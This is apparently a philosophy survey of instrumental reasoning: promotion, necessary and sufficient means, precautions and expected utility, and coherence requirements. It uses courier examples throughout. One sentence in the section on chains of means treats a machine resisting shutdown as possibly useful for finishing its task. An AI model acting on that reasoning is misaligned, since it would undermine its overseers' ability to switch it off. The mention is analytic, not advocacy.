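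Sharadin and Dellsén make a similar objection in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*. Their example is Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon. There is a 0.88 probability that he will train regularly, which would give him a 0.95 chance of finishing. There is a 0.1 probability that he will train sporadically, which would give him a 0.2 chance, and a 0.02 probability that he will not train at all, which would give him a 0.001 chance. Before he chooses, his overall chance is about 0.86, so training sporadically would lower it to 0.2. On Lin's account, sporadic training therefore works against his goal, even though it gives him a far better chance than not training.

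Elson's own solution is to set the baseline as low as possible. An action promotes an end if it makes the end more likely than some other available action would. (Bedke's definition of a means, which compares an action with the worst the agent could do, is similar.) Elson accepts that this makes promotion easy to achieve. Sharadin and Dellsén prefer to drop the single baseline and say that one action promotes an end *rather than* another. The proposals give these verdicts on sporadic training, which leaves Bertie with a 0.2 chance of finishing:

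| Baseline | Chance of finishing at the baseline | Does sporadic training promote finishing? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.001 | Yes |
| Whatever he would otherwise do | 0.93 | No |
| The chance before he acts | 0.86 | No |
| The worst available option | 0.001 | Yes |
| A named alternative | 0.001 or 0.95 | Yes, rather than no training; no, rather than regular training |

It seems best to measure usefulness against a named alternative. Every row uses the same three probabilities, and the verdicts differ only because the word "promote" leaves the comparison unstated. Sharadin and Dellsén suggest that when people don't name an alternative, they usually mean not performing the action, which explains why Finlay's baseline is so often the right one in conversation.

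### Whether promoting an end requires raising its probability

Behrends and DiPaolo drew the more radical conclusion that an action might be able to promote an end without making it more likely than any baseline. In one of their cases, Julie presses a button that is certain to satisfy her desire. She doesn't know that a man called Black would have satisfied the desire if she hadn't pressed it. Black never does anything, so it seems odd that his mere presence could stop her action from counting as promotion.

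Fischer (2017), in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, defends the link between promotion and probability. In his example, a man wants to read a letter today. If he doesn't fetch it from the post box, his wife will bring it to him later in the day. He will read it today either way, so fetching it changes only how he gets it. Fischer argues that if reasons come from desires, only differences to the outcome matter, because the man doesn't care who fetches the letter. He also doubts that intuitions about such cases are reliable. Causing something and making it more likely nearly always go together in everyday life, so we have had little practice in telling which of the two we mean by "promote".

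Fischer's answer is more convincing as a guide to what to choose. Someone under attack, for example, should fire the interceptor that adds most to the chance of stopping the missile. Behrends and DiPaolo's examples show that people also use "promote" for actions that help to produce a result, whether or not the result depended on them.

Sharadin has a different objection, based on ends that nobody can achieve. Suppose someone wants none of her desires to be satisfied. Satisfying that desire would mean that at least one of her desires was satisfied, so its probability is always zero and nothing can raise it. Yet a pill that frustrated most of her other desires would seem to bring her closer to what she wants. Sharadin and Dellsén therefore measure promotion by *expected fit*, which is how closely each possible outcome matches the desire, weighted by the outcome's probability. Lin replies that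 such a person presumably also wants as few satisfied desires as possible, and that this second desire explains the pill's appeal. Lin thinks that if she had only the impossible desire, even mild unpleasantness would be enough reason not to take the pill. Sharadin and Dellsén do not share that intuition.

Few agents have ends that are impossible in this way, but many have ends that they can achieve in part, and expected fit is useful for these. Suppose the courier has 20 parcels and wants to deliver as many as possible. Her chance of delivering all 20 is a poor measure of her prospects. A better measure is the expected number of deliveries, which charging the van might raise from 12 to 18.

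### The second drug

The probability of an outcome also doesn't show how the outcome comes about. Tian and Pearl note that PN and PS are too crude when a cause works through several stages, and that a full account has to include the process in between.

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives an influential account of what it takes to be part of such a process. In its example, investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. But it was sufficient together with the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, and those other conditions would not have been enough without it. Mackie called the short circuit an *INUS condition*, meaning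 an insufficient but necessary part of a group of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

A is an INUS condition of P if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Many productive means are INUS conditions. For the courier, A could be driving over the bridge, X everything else that route requires, such as holding the parcel and having enough charge, and Y the routes by ferry.

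When the courier has taken the bridge and not the ferry, the bridge is also what Mackie calls necessary *post factum*, meaning that it belongs to every sufficient set of conditions that was actually present. This is a weaker condition than a high PN. If she would otherwise have taken the ferry, the delivery would have happened anyway, so PN is low.

In the case of the second drug, Drug 1 was certain to relieve the pain by itself. When Drug 2 is added, the two combine into a third drug, which relieves the pain instead. The probability of relief is 1 with or without Drug 2, so the difference is zero. PN is also zero, because the patient would have recovered without Drug 2. PS is undefined, because it applies only when the patient does not get Drug 2 and remains in pain, which never happens here.

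If we apply Mackie's definition to the pain relief as a whole, Drug 2 isn't an INUS condition either. Drug 1 is sufficient by itself, so Drug 2 is redundant in any set of conditions that includes Drug 1. But if we follow the process step by step, Drug 2 is needed to form the third drug, which relieves the pain. Mackie allowed for special cases in which a cause is both unnecessary and redundant, even in the circumstances, and Drug 2 appears to be one of them.

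Hall's distinction describes the case more directly. Drug 2 helps to produce the relief, but the relief doesn't depend on it. Drug 2 would also be useful if Drug 1 alone worked in only 95 per cent of patients and the third drug worked in all of them. Adding Drug 2 would then raise the chance of relief by 0.05, although its part in the chemistry would be unchanged.

### What "practically necessary" can mean

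A means is strictly necessary only if the probability of success without it is exactly zero. That is hard to guarantee where chance plays any part. Even with the bridge closed and the ferry out of service, someone with a motorboat might happen to pass the landing. The means that are still strictly necessary are mostly those that are part of the description of the end. For example, delivering a parcel in person includes holding it.

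Watson and Beckers turn this observation into an assumption they call a *margin condition*. It requires every relevant chance to stay at least a small distance away from 0 and 1, whatever the hidden background, so no means is strictly necessary or strictly sufficient. With this assumption, the same data can narrow down PN and PS further. They tested this on a model fitted to census data on education and income, with age as the hidden factor. When they set the margin to its true value in that model, about 0.12, the range of possible values for PN narrowed from 0.344 wide to 0.069. But they warn that if the assumed margin is too large, the range may not contain the true value.

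In everyday speech, people can call something "the only way" even if they think another way has a small chance of working. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes that she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car, but also thinks there is a very small chance she could make it by bicycle. Most people would understand her if she said that stealing the car was the only way.

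We can call a means practically necessary if the best chance of success without it is at most some small fraction, say one twentieth, of the chance with it. The definition compares the two chances because a tiny chance without the means is not enough. Nobody has more than a tiny chance of winning the lottery, so by that standard wearing a hat would be practically necessary for winning it. With a threshold of one twentieth, PN is at least 0.95 when there is no confounding and the comparison is with the best alternative.

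On this definition, the lottery ticket is still necessary and the hat is not. Charging the van isn't necessary, because the courier keeps two thirds of her chance without it. The bridge is necessary if the ferry is out of service and her only other option is the leaky rowing boat, which gets her across one time in fifty. How small the fraction should be depends on what is at stake, since a chance of one in fifty may be worth taking when nothing else is left.

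Practical necessity also depends on the agent's abilities. A strong rower who could cross in the same boat nine times out of ten would still do better to take the bridge, but the bridge would be merely useful to him.

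## Turning a probabilistic causal claim into a precaution

A *precaution* is an action that an agent takes to lower the probability of something that would harm it or block its end. A familiar argument for one is that smoking causes cancer, so if you want to avoid cancer, you should not smoke. The advice is good, but abstaining from smoking isn't a necessary means of avoiding cancer, because many people smoke all their lives and never develop it. Nor is it sufficient, because some people who have never smoked develop cancer.

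Smoking makes cancer more likely, so the advice not to smoke means only that a person has a better chance of avoiding cancer if she doesn't smoke than if she does. The word "causes" makes this easy to miss because it can suggest the tempting view Mackie began from, that a cause is both necessary and sufficient for its effect. If that were true of smoking, all smokers and nobody else would get cancer.

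The advice not to smoke also leaves open what she does instead. She could switch to chewing tobacco, so the advice assumes that she will replace cigarettes with something less harmful.

### From a causal law to advice

A correlation is not enough to support a precaution. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright, 1979) distinguishes laws of association, which state how often two things occur together, from causal laws, which state what makes things happen. Cancer is presumably more common among people with nicotine-stained fingers, but scrubbing off the stains would not protect them from it.

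The agent also has to be able to control the cause. Niiniluoto (1993), in *The Aim and Structure of Applied Research*, explained how to turn a law of the form "X causes A in situation B" into a technical norm. If people can bring X about, the law supports the advice to do X in situation B if you want A. If they can't, the law is useful only for prediction. Putting the Moon between the Sun and the Earth would produce an eclipse, but nobody can move the Moon. Similarly, growing old raises the risk of cancer, but nobody can stop growing old as a precaution.

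A precaution turns the law around, because A is now something the agent wants to avoid. This swaps necessity and sufficiency.

| How X is related to the harm | How avoiding X is related to avoiding the harm |
|---|---|
| X is sufficient for it | Necessary |
| X is necessary for it | Sufficient |
| X makes it more likely | Makes avoiding it more likely |

Niiniluoto borrows an example of the first kind from the philosopher Mario Bunge. Iron loses its magnetism above 770°C, so anyone who wants to keep iron magnetic has to keep it cooler than that. Measles is an example of the second kind. Nobody gets measles without the virus, so avoiding infection is enough to avoid the disease. Smoking belongs in the third row.

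Niiniluoto writes the probabilistic law as "X tends to cause (with probability p) A". When A is a harm, p alone cannot support a precaution, because it doesn't show how many people would have come to harm without X.

### Weaker technical norms

The norm about heating the hut is true if heating is necessary. Niiniluoto also allowed two weaker kinds of norm, each with its own truth condition.

| Advice to someone who wants A in situation B | True if and only if |
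|---|---|
| "You ought to do X" | X is a necessary cause of A in B |
| "It is rational for you to do X" | X is a sufficient cause of A in B |
| "It is profitable for you to do X" | X is a probabilistic cause of A in B |

Zwart and colleagues define two kinds of sufficient means. An action is *strongly* sufficient if the agent can take it and it always leads to the end. It is *weakly* sufficient if there is some way of reaching the end by taking it. Neither definition captures the advice not to smoke. Not smoking isn't strongly sufficient for avoiding cancer, and weak sufficiency is too easy to achieve. Some smokers avoid cancer, so smoking is weakly sufficient too.

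They also point out a gap in the strong definition. Under it, anything someone starts before sunset and finishes afterwards counts as a sufficient means to the sun's setting. Likewise, wearing a hat counts as a sufficient precaution against any harm that was never going to happen. The probabilistic norm excludes hat-wearing, provided that a "probabilistic cause" must make the end more likely.

Niiniluoto's labels "rational" and "profitable" can mislead. A sufficient precaution may have drawbacks that outweigh the harm it prevents, and it would be strange to call that rational. A precaution that lowers a risk very slightly may not be profitable in any ordinary sense. He has two answers. The first is that the end A should include everything the agent values about the consequences of X, including side effects. The second, in a note, is a more general norm for what an agent should do given its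 values, beliefs and decision rule. The second is more practical for most precautions, because we can keep "avoid cancer" as the end and weigh the drawbacks separately.

### "Must" and "ought"

Niiniluoto used "ought" for the strongest of his three norms, but in everyday English "ought" is usually weaker than "must" or "have to". Von Wright called "must" "somehow stronger", although Zwart and colleagues note that he played down the difference elsewhere.

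In *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters*, the linguists von Fintel and Iatridou (2006) state the difference precisely by considering all the possible situations that fit the relevant facts, such as the geography and the train timetable.

- "To reach the end, you *must* (or *have to*) do X" is true if and only if you do X in all the situations in which you reach the end.
- "To reach the end, you *ought to* (or *should*) do X" is true if and only if you do X in all the *best* of those situations, judged by whatever else you care about.

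Suppose two roads lead from the bridge to the clinic, and the courier prefers the valley road because it has fewer potholes. "To get to the clinic, you have to take the valley road" is then false, but "you ought to take the valley road" is true. Von Fintel and Iatridou discuss a similar case, devised by the linguist Janneke Huitink, in which two trains go to Harlem and one is carrying a footballer the traveller wants to meet, so she ought to take that train but doesn't have to.

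If a landslide closes the other road, "must" becomes correct and "should" sounds odd, although "should" is still true by the definition above. Similarly, Hohaus, Weingartz and Boomars (2024) judge that if only one line goes to Harlem, "you must take the A-line" is natural and "you should take the A-line" is not. A listener who hears "should" can therefore usually infer that there is another way.

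Taken literally, "to avoid cancer, you must not smoke" is too strong, because it would be true only if everyone who avoided cancer was a non-smoker. But the condition for "ought" also gives the wrong result for smoking. Suppose someone enjoys smoking and minds nothing about it except the risk of cancer. Among the situations in which she avoids cancer, the best for her are those in which she smokes and is lucky. The condition therefore makes "you ought not to smoke" false, however much smoking raises her risk.

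The condition covers only situations in which the agent succeeds, so it leaves out how likely success is. That does no harm for the roads, because both are certain to reach the clinic, but a precaution is meant to make success more likely. *Weak Necessity*, a chapter on words such as "ought", separates weak necessity based on probability from weak necessity based on priorities. Advice about precautions seems to need both, because the adviser has to weigh a lower risk against whatever else the agent wants.

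The "if you want" form doesn't reliably indicate a means either. Condoravdi and Lauer (2016), in *Anankastic conditionals*, discuss the sentence "If you want to eat chocolate, you should try thinking about something else." The speaker is recommending a precaution against eating chocolate, not a way of getting it.

### What a precaution is worth

Suppose the courier leaves her van outside the clinic with other parcels in it, and losing them would have a disutility of 1,000. If she leaves the van unlocked, there is a 2 per cent chance that a thief will take the parcels. Locking it cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent.

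If 1,000 couriers left their vans unlocked, thieves would rob about 20 of them. If they all locked their vans, thieves would rob about 5. Locking prevents 15 thefts per 1,000 couriers, or about one for every 67 (1 / 0.015 ≈ 66.7). Most of those 67 would have kept their parcels anyway, and nobody can tell beforehand which courier the lock will protect.

For a single courier, locking lowers the expected loss from 20 to 5, so it is worth up to 15. In general, if a precaution lowers the probability of a loss L from r₀ to r₁, an agent that maximises expected utility should take it when its cost c is below the threshold:

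c < (r₀ − r₁) × L

Now suppose that she could also fit an alarm, which would cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. About 1,000 couriers would have to fit one to prevent a single theft, and the alarm is worth only up to 1 to each of them. If locking and the alarm cost 2 each, the totals are:

| Precautions | Risk | Expected loss | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Lock | 0.5% | 5 | 2 | 7 |
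| Lock and alarm | 0.4% | 4 | 4 | 8 |

She should lock the van and stop there. The alarm would make her parcels safer, but it costs more than the extra safety is worth. If it cost 0.50, she should fit it, and if precautions were free, she should take every one that lowers the risk. Similarly, an agent that cares only about avoiding one harm has no reason to stop adding precautions until they start to compete with each other for the same time or money.

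The value of a precaution also depends on which others the agent has already taken. If the alarm always removes a fifth of the remaining risk, fitting it to an unlocked van would cut the risk from 2 to 1.6 per cent, so the alarm would be worth up to 4. An agent that considered the alarm first would buy it for 2, then lock the van, and end up with the total of 8 instead of 7.

Some precautions are more useful together than alone. If the van has two doors and a thief can easily try both, locking one may achieve nothing, while locking both cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent. An agent that judged each lock separately would lock neither. So before it stops adding precautions, it should check whether any combination of the remaining ones is worth taking.

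These thresholds depend on estimates of risk. Niiniluoto discusses how to choose between two models of how radiation harms health. For a purely theoretical question, the penalty for a wrong model could be its distance from the truth. But if the model will be used to set safety limits, he suggests that the penalty could be heavier for errors that understate the risk. This is sensible, but one can count the same caution twice. If the courier doubles her estimates of the risk to be safe, she will accept a disutility of up to 30 for locking the van, although the disutility of 1,000 already accounts for how bad a theft would be.

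Two advisers who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether a courier should lock her van if they use different decision rules. Niiniluoto mentions *minimax*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If she locks it, the worst outcome is that she pays for the lock and a thief robs her anyway. That is worse than a theft alone, so under minimax she should not lock it. The same reasoning rules out any precaution that has a cost and leaves the harm possible, unless the precaution also makes the harm less severe. If a lock made theft impossible, paying almost 1,000 for it would be the right choice under minimax.

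### Changing the end

A precaution can look necessary because someone has changed the end without saying so. Locking the van is merely useful if the courier's end is to avoid a theft, but becomes necessary if her end is to keep the risk of theft below 1 per cent and the alarm is her only other option, because the alarm alone leaves the risk at 1.6 per cent.

The new end changes how much she should pay to lock the van. Locking it is worth up to 15 as a way of avoiding the theft. But if her end is to keep the risk below 1 per cent, she has to lock the van even at a cost of 100, or give up that end. Reducing the risk from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent achieves the new end, so reducing it further to 0.1 per cent does nothing more for that end.

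In one of Niiniluoto's examples, we ought to accept a disarmament programme if we wish to increase the probability of peace. If the programme does make peace more likely, it is merely useful for peace but *sufficient* for increasing the probability of peace. It is not necessary for increasing that probability if a trade agreement would also do so.

Some limits on risk are genuine ends. An insurer might refuse to cover the van if the risk is above 1 per cent, or the law might set a limit. But we can make almost any effective precaution necessary by choosing the right limit. A limit of 0.45 per cent would make the alarm necessary too. "You must not smoke" may be literally true for someone whose end is to keep her risk of lung cancer below a certain level, but then we should ask where that level came from.

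An observer can sometimes tell which end an agent has by offering it a further precaution. If the courier has already cut the risk to 0.5 per cent and still pays for an alarm, she probably wanted more than to keep it below 1 per cent.

### Chains of means

Many precautions serve their goal indirectly. The courier phones the porter so that he will leave the gate open, and she needs the gate open to deliver the parcel. Whether the call is necessary for the delivery depends on both the link from the call to the open gate and the link from the open gate to the delivery.

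If M is necessary for N, and N is necessary for the end, then M is necessary for the end. Every route to the end passes through N, and the part of the route up to N is a route to N, so it must include M.

This is why the call was necessary when the porter was certain to lock the gate without it. But suppose he forgets to lock it on 3 evenings in 10, and a call raises the chance of finding it open to 9 in 10. The open gate is still necessary, but the call isn't, because the courier may find the gate open without having phoned. When an obstacle must be absent, a precaution that only makes its absence more likely is at most useful. Similarly, staying switched on may be necessary for a machine to finish its task, but resisting shutdown is at most useful if it's possible that nobody will try to switch the machine off.

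(The call could still be necessary for some other reason, for instance if the clinic accepts only parcels that someone has announced by phone. But that necessity would not come from the gate.)

If the rest of the trip succeeds with probability 0.9 once the gate is open, the call raises the chance of delivery from 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The gain of 0.54 is the product of the gains at the two links:

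(0.9 − 0.3) × (0.9 − 0) = 0.54

We can multiply the gains like this when M affects the end only through N, and N helps equally whether or not M makes a difference. Gains usually shrink along a chain. If each of three links adds 0.5 to the probability of the next step, the whole chain adds only 0.125 to the probability of the end, so a precaution several steps from the end may be worth very little even if every step is sound.

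| First link | Second link | What the chain shows about the first means |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Necessary | It is necessary |
| Useful | Necessary | It is at most useful |
| Necessary | Useful | It is at most useful |
| Useful | Useful | It is at most useful |

"At most" is important because each step from a means to an end can make the next more likely without the means making the end more likely. Suppose two porters work on alternate evenings. The first opens the gate only if someone phones, but nobody is there to accept parcels on his evenings. The second ignores calls and leaves the gate open half the time, and on his evenings the courier delivers the parcel whenever the gate is open.

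If she doesn't know who is on duty, a call raises the chance of an open gate from 0.25 to 0.75, and opening the gate raises the chance of delivery from 0 to 0.5. The call doesn't raise the chance of delivery, even though multiplying the two gains gives 0.25. She delivers the parcel on a quarter of evenings whether or not she calls, because the call opens the gate only on evenings when an open gate doesn't help.

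A precaution's side effects can even lower the overall chance of success. Suppose that, with the single forgetful porter, she has to drive to his house to ask him in person. Asking still raises the chance of an open gate from 0.3 to 0.9, but the detour cuts the chance that the rest of the trip will succeed from 0.9 to 0.25. Her overall chance then falls from 0.27 to about 0.23. It is therefore safest to judge whether a precaution is useful by comparing the chance of reaching the end with and without it, rather than by whether each link looks helpful.

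## Judging what a rational agent must do about each kind of means

Suppose the ferry is the courier's only way across the river, and she refuses to board it. We can criticise her in two ways. We can say that she has good reason to deliver the parcel, and therefore good reason to board. Or we can say that her attitudes don't fit together, because she still intends to deliver the parcel and knows that she must board the ferry to do so.

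The difference between having a reason to take a means and being irrational for not taking it is clearest when the end is bad. Raz (2005) observes in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that adopting the goal of killing someone does not give a would-be murderer a reason to poison him. But if the would-be murderer keeps that goal and never takes the steps it requires, he is irrational in the same way as someone who neglects a worthy end.

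### The coherence requirement

An agent is *instrumentally incoherent* at a time t if all of the following are true:

- it intends at t to achieve an end E;
- it believes at t that it will achieve E only if it intends at t to take a means M; and
- it does not intend at t to take M.

In Raz's example, a woman has resolved to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable agreement that anyone in this state violates some requirement, but no such agreement about what the requirement is or whether we always have reason to obey it.

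The requirement depends on what the agent believes, not on what is true. If the bridge has closed and the courier hasn't heard, the ferry is necessary, but she can coherently plan to drive. If she wrongly believes the bridge has closed, it is incoherent for her to intend the delivery and refuse the ferry, even though she could drive across.

An agent is also rationally required to intend a means only if she believes that *intending* it is necessary for her end. Suppose a dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because she expects to remove the tooth whether or not she intends it. But she won't remove the tooth unless she intends to use her instruments, so it would be incoherent for her not to intend that. Someone who knows that the pain is necessary can therefore predict that the dentist will cause it, but can't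 infer that she intends it.

Finally, the agent has to believe that intending the means *now* is necessary. A new doctoral student may know that she will eventually have to submit final paperwork, but she need not intend to submit it yet, because she can trust herself to form the intention when the time comes. Brunero adds in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* that people need some time to bring their intentions into line with their beliefs, although nobody can say exactly how long.

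In Brunero's main example, neither excuse applies. Someone intends to swim in a race tomorrow and believes he must intend to register online to do so. He has had plenty of time to think about it and registration is about to close, but he still doesn't intend to register. Few everyday failures meet all these conditions, and Raz has suggested that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

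### Declining one of several means

We can't get a similar requirement for sufficient means by replacing "only if" with "if". Brunero considers someone who intends to donate to a charity, knows that he could either post a cheque or put cash in a donation box, and decides to post the cheque. He isn't irrational for not intending to use the box, even though using it would also be sufficient.

Similarly, the courier can decline the bridge when the ferry is running. But she can't coherently decline both if she believes they are the only crossings and that she has to choose one now. "Bridge or ferry" is then a disjunctive landmark, and she believes she will make the delivery only if she intends to take one or the other. The requirement therefore applies to choosing one of the means, but not to any particular one.

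### Giving up the end

The courier can stop being incoherent by intending to take the ferry, but she can also give up the delivery. To allow for this, many philosophers read the requirement as having *wide scope*:

Rationality requires that [if you intend E, and believe you will achieve E only if you intend M, then you intend M].

The brackets show that the requirement covers the whole "if" statement. It forbids a combination of attitudes but doesn't require any one of them. On the *narrow-scope* reading, if you have the intention and the belief, rationality requires you to intend M.

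The narrow-scope reading has an awkward result if we also assume that people ought to do whatever rationality requires. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On this reading, he ought to intend the killing. On the wide-scope reading, he ought only to either intend the killing, give up his intention to stay in power, or revise his belief. An agent that changes its goal therefore doesn't violate the requirement.

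The usual objection is that these ways of becoming coherent do not seem equally rational. If the courier dislikes ferries, she could persuade herself that the bridge is open, but that looks worse than taking the ferry or cancelling the delivery. Cancelling the delivery, in turn, looks more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

The point about belief isn't very damaging. If all the courier's evidence shows that the bridge is closed, she violates a different requirement by deciding that it is open, so we can criticise her without changing the coherence requirement. The point about dropping the end is harder to answer, but it concerns how to describe the agent afterwards, since both sides agree that she is no longer incoherent.

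The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a more serious difficulty. Suppose the ruler can change neither his intention nor his belief, so he can comply only by intending the killing. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to do whatever is necessary for that, then he ought to intend the killing after all.

Michael Bratman replies that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves. Someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself with respect to it, so the reason to be coherent doesn't apply. But the ruler may not know that his intention is fixed. If he deliberates carefully and then decides on the killing, he seems to be governing himself, and the unwelcome conclusion still follows.

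Raz objects that even an agent that can change its ends faces a version of this problem. If the ruler has a reason to do one of several things, he has some reason to do each, because doing any of them would satisfy that reason. He would therefore have some reason to intend the killing. Raz concludes that the fault in such cases is a malfunction in the agent's capacity to respond to what it takes to be reasons, much like dithering or constantly changing one's mind, rather than a failure to do what one has reason to do.

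John Broome denies that a reason to do one of several things gives you a reason to do each of them. You have a reason to relieve your hunger, and killing yourself would relieve it, but it seems wrong to say that you have any reason to kill yourself when you could eat a sandwich. Raz can reply that you do have such a reason, but it is so heavily outweighed that nobody would mention it. A defender of the wide-scope view can then say the same about the ruler's reason to kill his rival.

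Way argues in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that three serious objections to the wide-scope view all depend on an assumption about the reasons behind the requirement, and that the view's defenders can reject this assumption. The remaining debate is mostly about where the requirement comes from. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, most philosophers agree that if there are any fundamental requirements of coherence, an instrumental one is among them.

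### How reasons pass from ends to means

Coherence doesn't depend on whether the end is worth pursuing. If it is, we can ask how much of the reason for pursuing it carries over to the means. Philosophers call this *transmission*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three simple principles for necessary means:

- Ought Necessity: if you ought to do E, and M is a necessary means to it, you ought to do M.
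- Strong Reasons Necessity: if you have a reason to do E, and M is a necessary means to it, that is an equally strong reason to do M.
- Weak Reasons Necessity: if you have a reason to do E, and M is a necessary means to it, that is some reason to do M.

Three matching principles replace "necessary" with "sufficient". Ought Sufficiency is the easiest to reject. Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska and could either fly there or travel free on a merchant ship. If flying would cost more than the job pays, she ought not to fly, even though flying is sufficient to get her there.

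The weaker sufficiency principles imply some very strange reasons. Kiesewetter and Gertken, in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, imagine a president with a mild headache who could take a pill or launch a nuclear missile that would kill her and hundreds of thousands of others. Either act would end the headache, so both principles give her a reason to launch the missile.

Mark Schroeder explains that when we say someone has a reason, we usually imply that it carries significant weight. On his view, the president does have a reason to launch, but saying so sounds absurd because the reason is massively outweighed. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that we often mention massively outweighed reasons without sounding odd. The reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings massively outweigh the reasons to save one other, but it sounds fine to say that there is a reason to save that one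 too. And even if we say explicitly that a reason may be negligible, it still seems wrong to say that a headache is a reason to launch a missile. This is a good reply, although it relies on intuitions about a very extreme case.

The sufficiency principles also cause trouble when we apply them repeatedly. In another of Kiesewetter and Gertken's examples, you have a reason to make a friend happy. Buying him a present is a means to making him happy, stealing his money is a means to buying the present, and killing him is a means to stealing his money. To avoid concluding that you have a reason to kill him, they allow reasons to pass to means only from things we have reason to do for their own sake. Killing your friend isn't a means to making him happy, so the restricted principles don't give you a reason to kill him.

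### A reason for everything

Ryan Millsap pointed out that combining the necessity and sufficiency principles leads to an even worse result. Suppose the courier has a reason to deliver the parcel, and consider throwing it into the river.

1. She can't deliver the parcel without doing at least one of two things: delivering it or throwing it into the river. So "deliver it or throw it into the river" is necessary for delivering it.
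2. By Weak Reasons Necessity, she has a reason to deliver it or throw it into the river.
3. Throwing it into the river is sufficient for delivering it or throwing it into the river.
4. By Weak Reasons Sufficiency, she has a reason to throw it into the river.

We could replace throwing the parcel into the river with any other action, so if she has a reason to do one thing, she has a reason to do everything she could do. Combining Ought Necessity with Ought Sufficiency causes a similar problem.

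One way to stop the argument is to deny step 2. Raz rejects the inference from a reason to do one thing to a reason to do "that or something else". Another way is to accept step 2 but apply Kiesewetter and Gertken's restriction at step 4. The courier's reason to "deliver it or throw it into the river" comes entirely from her reason to deliver it, so it can't give her further reasons to take sufficient means to doing one or the other.

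A chain of necessary means doesn't have this problem, because every step in it is necessary for the end. But a sufficient means to an intermediate step can prevent the end. In another of Millsap's examples, Kenny has a reason to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is necessary, and baking one giant loaf would be sufficient for that step, but it would use up the flour needed for the cake.

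### Raz's principle for plans

Raz's *facilitative principle* applies to whole plans, whether or not they are necessary. If you have an undefeated reason to do something (one that no competing reason has overridden), you have a reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make it possible, but only one.

Suppose three films, A, B and C, are showing, you can see only one, and you have better reason to see either A or B than to see C. You have a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, but no reason to buy one for C, even though C is a good film. Once you have bought a ticket for A, you have better reason to see A than B, so your reason to buy a ticket for B disappears.

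The principle also requires a plan to be feasible and to have a reasonable chance of working. You may have a reason to visit your grandmother on Easter Island today, but you have no reason to buy a plane ticket if a strike has grounded all flights. You have a reason to take an individual step only if you have adopted the plan it belongs to. So if the courier could cross by bridge or ferry and chooses the bridge, she has no reason to buy a ferry ticket.

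These reasons do not depend on the agent's ends. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to feed the child and therefore a reason to buy food. The coherence requirement can't explain what is wrong with her failing to buy it, because she doesn't intend to feed the child.

Reasons for different plans can also differ in strength, because each plan has its own advantages and drawbacks. This makes Raz's principle more realistic than the simple sufficiency principles, but it still implies that the president has a reason to launch the missile, since she has an undefeated reason to get rid of her headache and the missile would certainly work. Raz has to say that her reason to launch it is negligible.

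### Professor Procrastinate's commission

Necessary means raise a different problem. Professor Procrastinate has been offered a commission to review a book. He ought to write the review, but he very probably never will. Since he can't write it without accepting the commission, Ought Necessity implies that he ought to accept, but many people would advise him to decline.

Suppose writing the review is worth 100, accepting but not writing it is worth −50, and declining is worth 0 because the editor can ask someone else. If Professor Procrastinate has a 0.05 chance of writing the review once he accepts, accepting has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 50 = −42.5. For Professor Dispatch, whose chance is 0.95, it is 92.5. So it would be a mistake for Procrastinate to accept unless he can stop procrastinating.

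Jackson and Pargetter hold that Procrastinate ought to accept *and* write the review, but also that he ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter replies that he could not then do everything he ought to do. This violates Joint Satisfiability, the principle that if you ought to do x and you ought to do y, you can do both. Anyone who keeps that principle and agrees that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review has to deny that he ought to decline.

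White (2016) argues in *Transmission Failures* that this defence fails because it relies on Joint Satisfiability and a principle about the transmission of reasons, and we should accept neither without qualification. The case gives White some support. "Accept the commission and write the review" is sensible advice about the whole project, because the reviewer could do both, while "Decline" is sensible advice about today's decision if we treat his later laziness as a fact. Each seems right for its own question, so it isn't surprising that he can't follow both.

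Raz's principle gives a less puzzling result. Every plan for reviewing the book begins with accepting, but no plan that begins that way has a reasonable chance of success, so on this principle Procrastinate has no reason to adopt one.

Procrastinate can coherently decline if he also stops intending to write the review. It would be incoherent for him to refuse while still intending to write it and believing that he has to intend to accept now.

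### Extending the requirement to other means

If coherence covered only necessary means, it would not apply to most practical decisions. Smith and Wedgwood have therefore suggested that it should also take into account beliefs about other means, and desires as well as intentions. Brunero examines a more specific rule from Sergio Tenenbaum, that it is irrational to pursue an end while knowingly taking none of the means sufficient for it. The donor satisfies this rule by posting the cheque, so ignoring the donation box is not irrational under it.

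Brunero's counterexample is Principled Patty, who chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on moral grounds. Instead, she lobbies the dean's advisers and writes a detailed request, though she isn't sure these efforts will succeed. She knowingly passes up the only means she believes to be sufficient, yet she seems perfectly rational.

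If she also believed that blackmail was *necessary*, it would be incoherent for her to keep intending the hire. So it matters a great deal whether she believes her other efforts might succeed.

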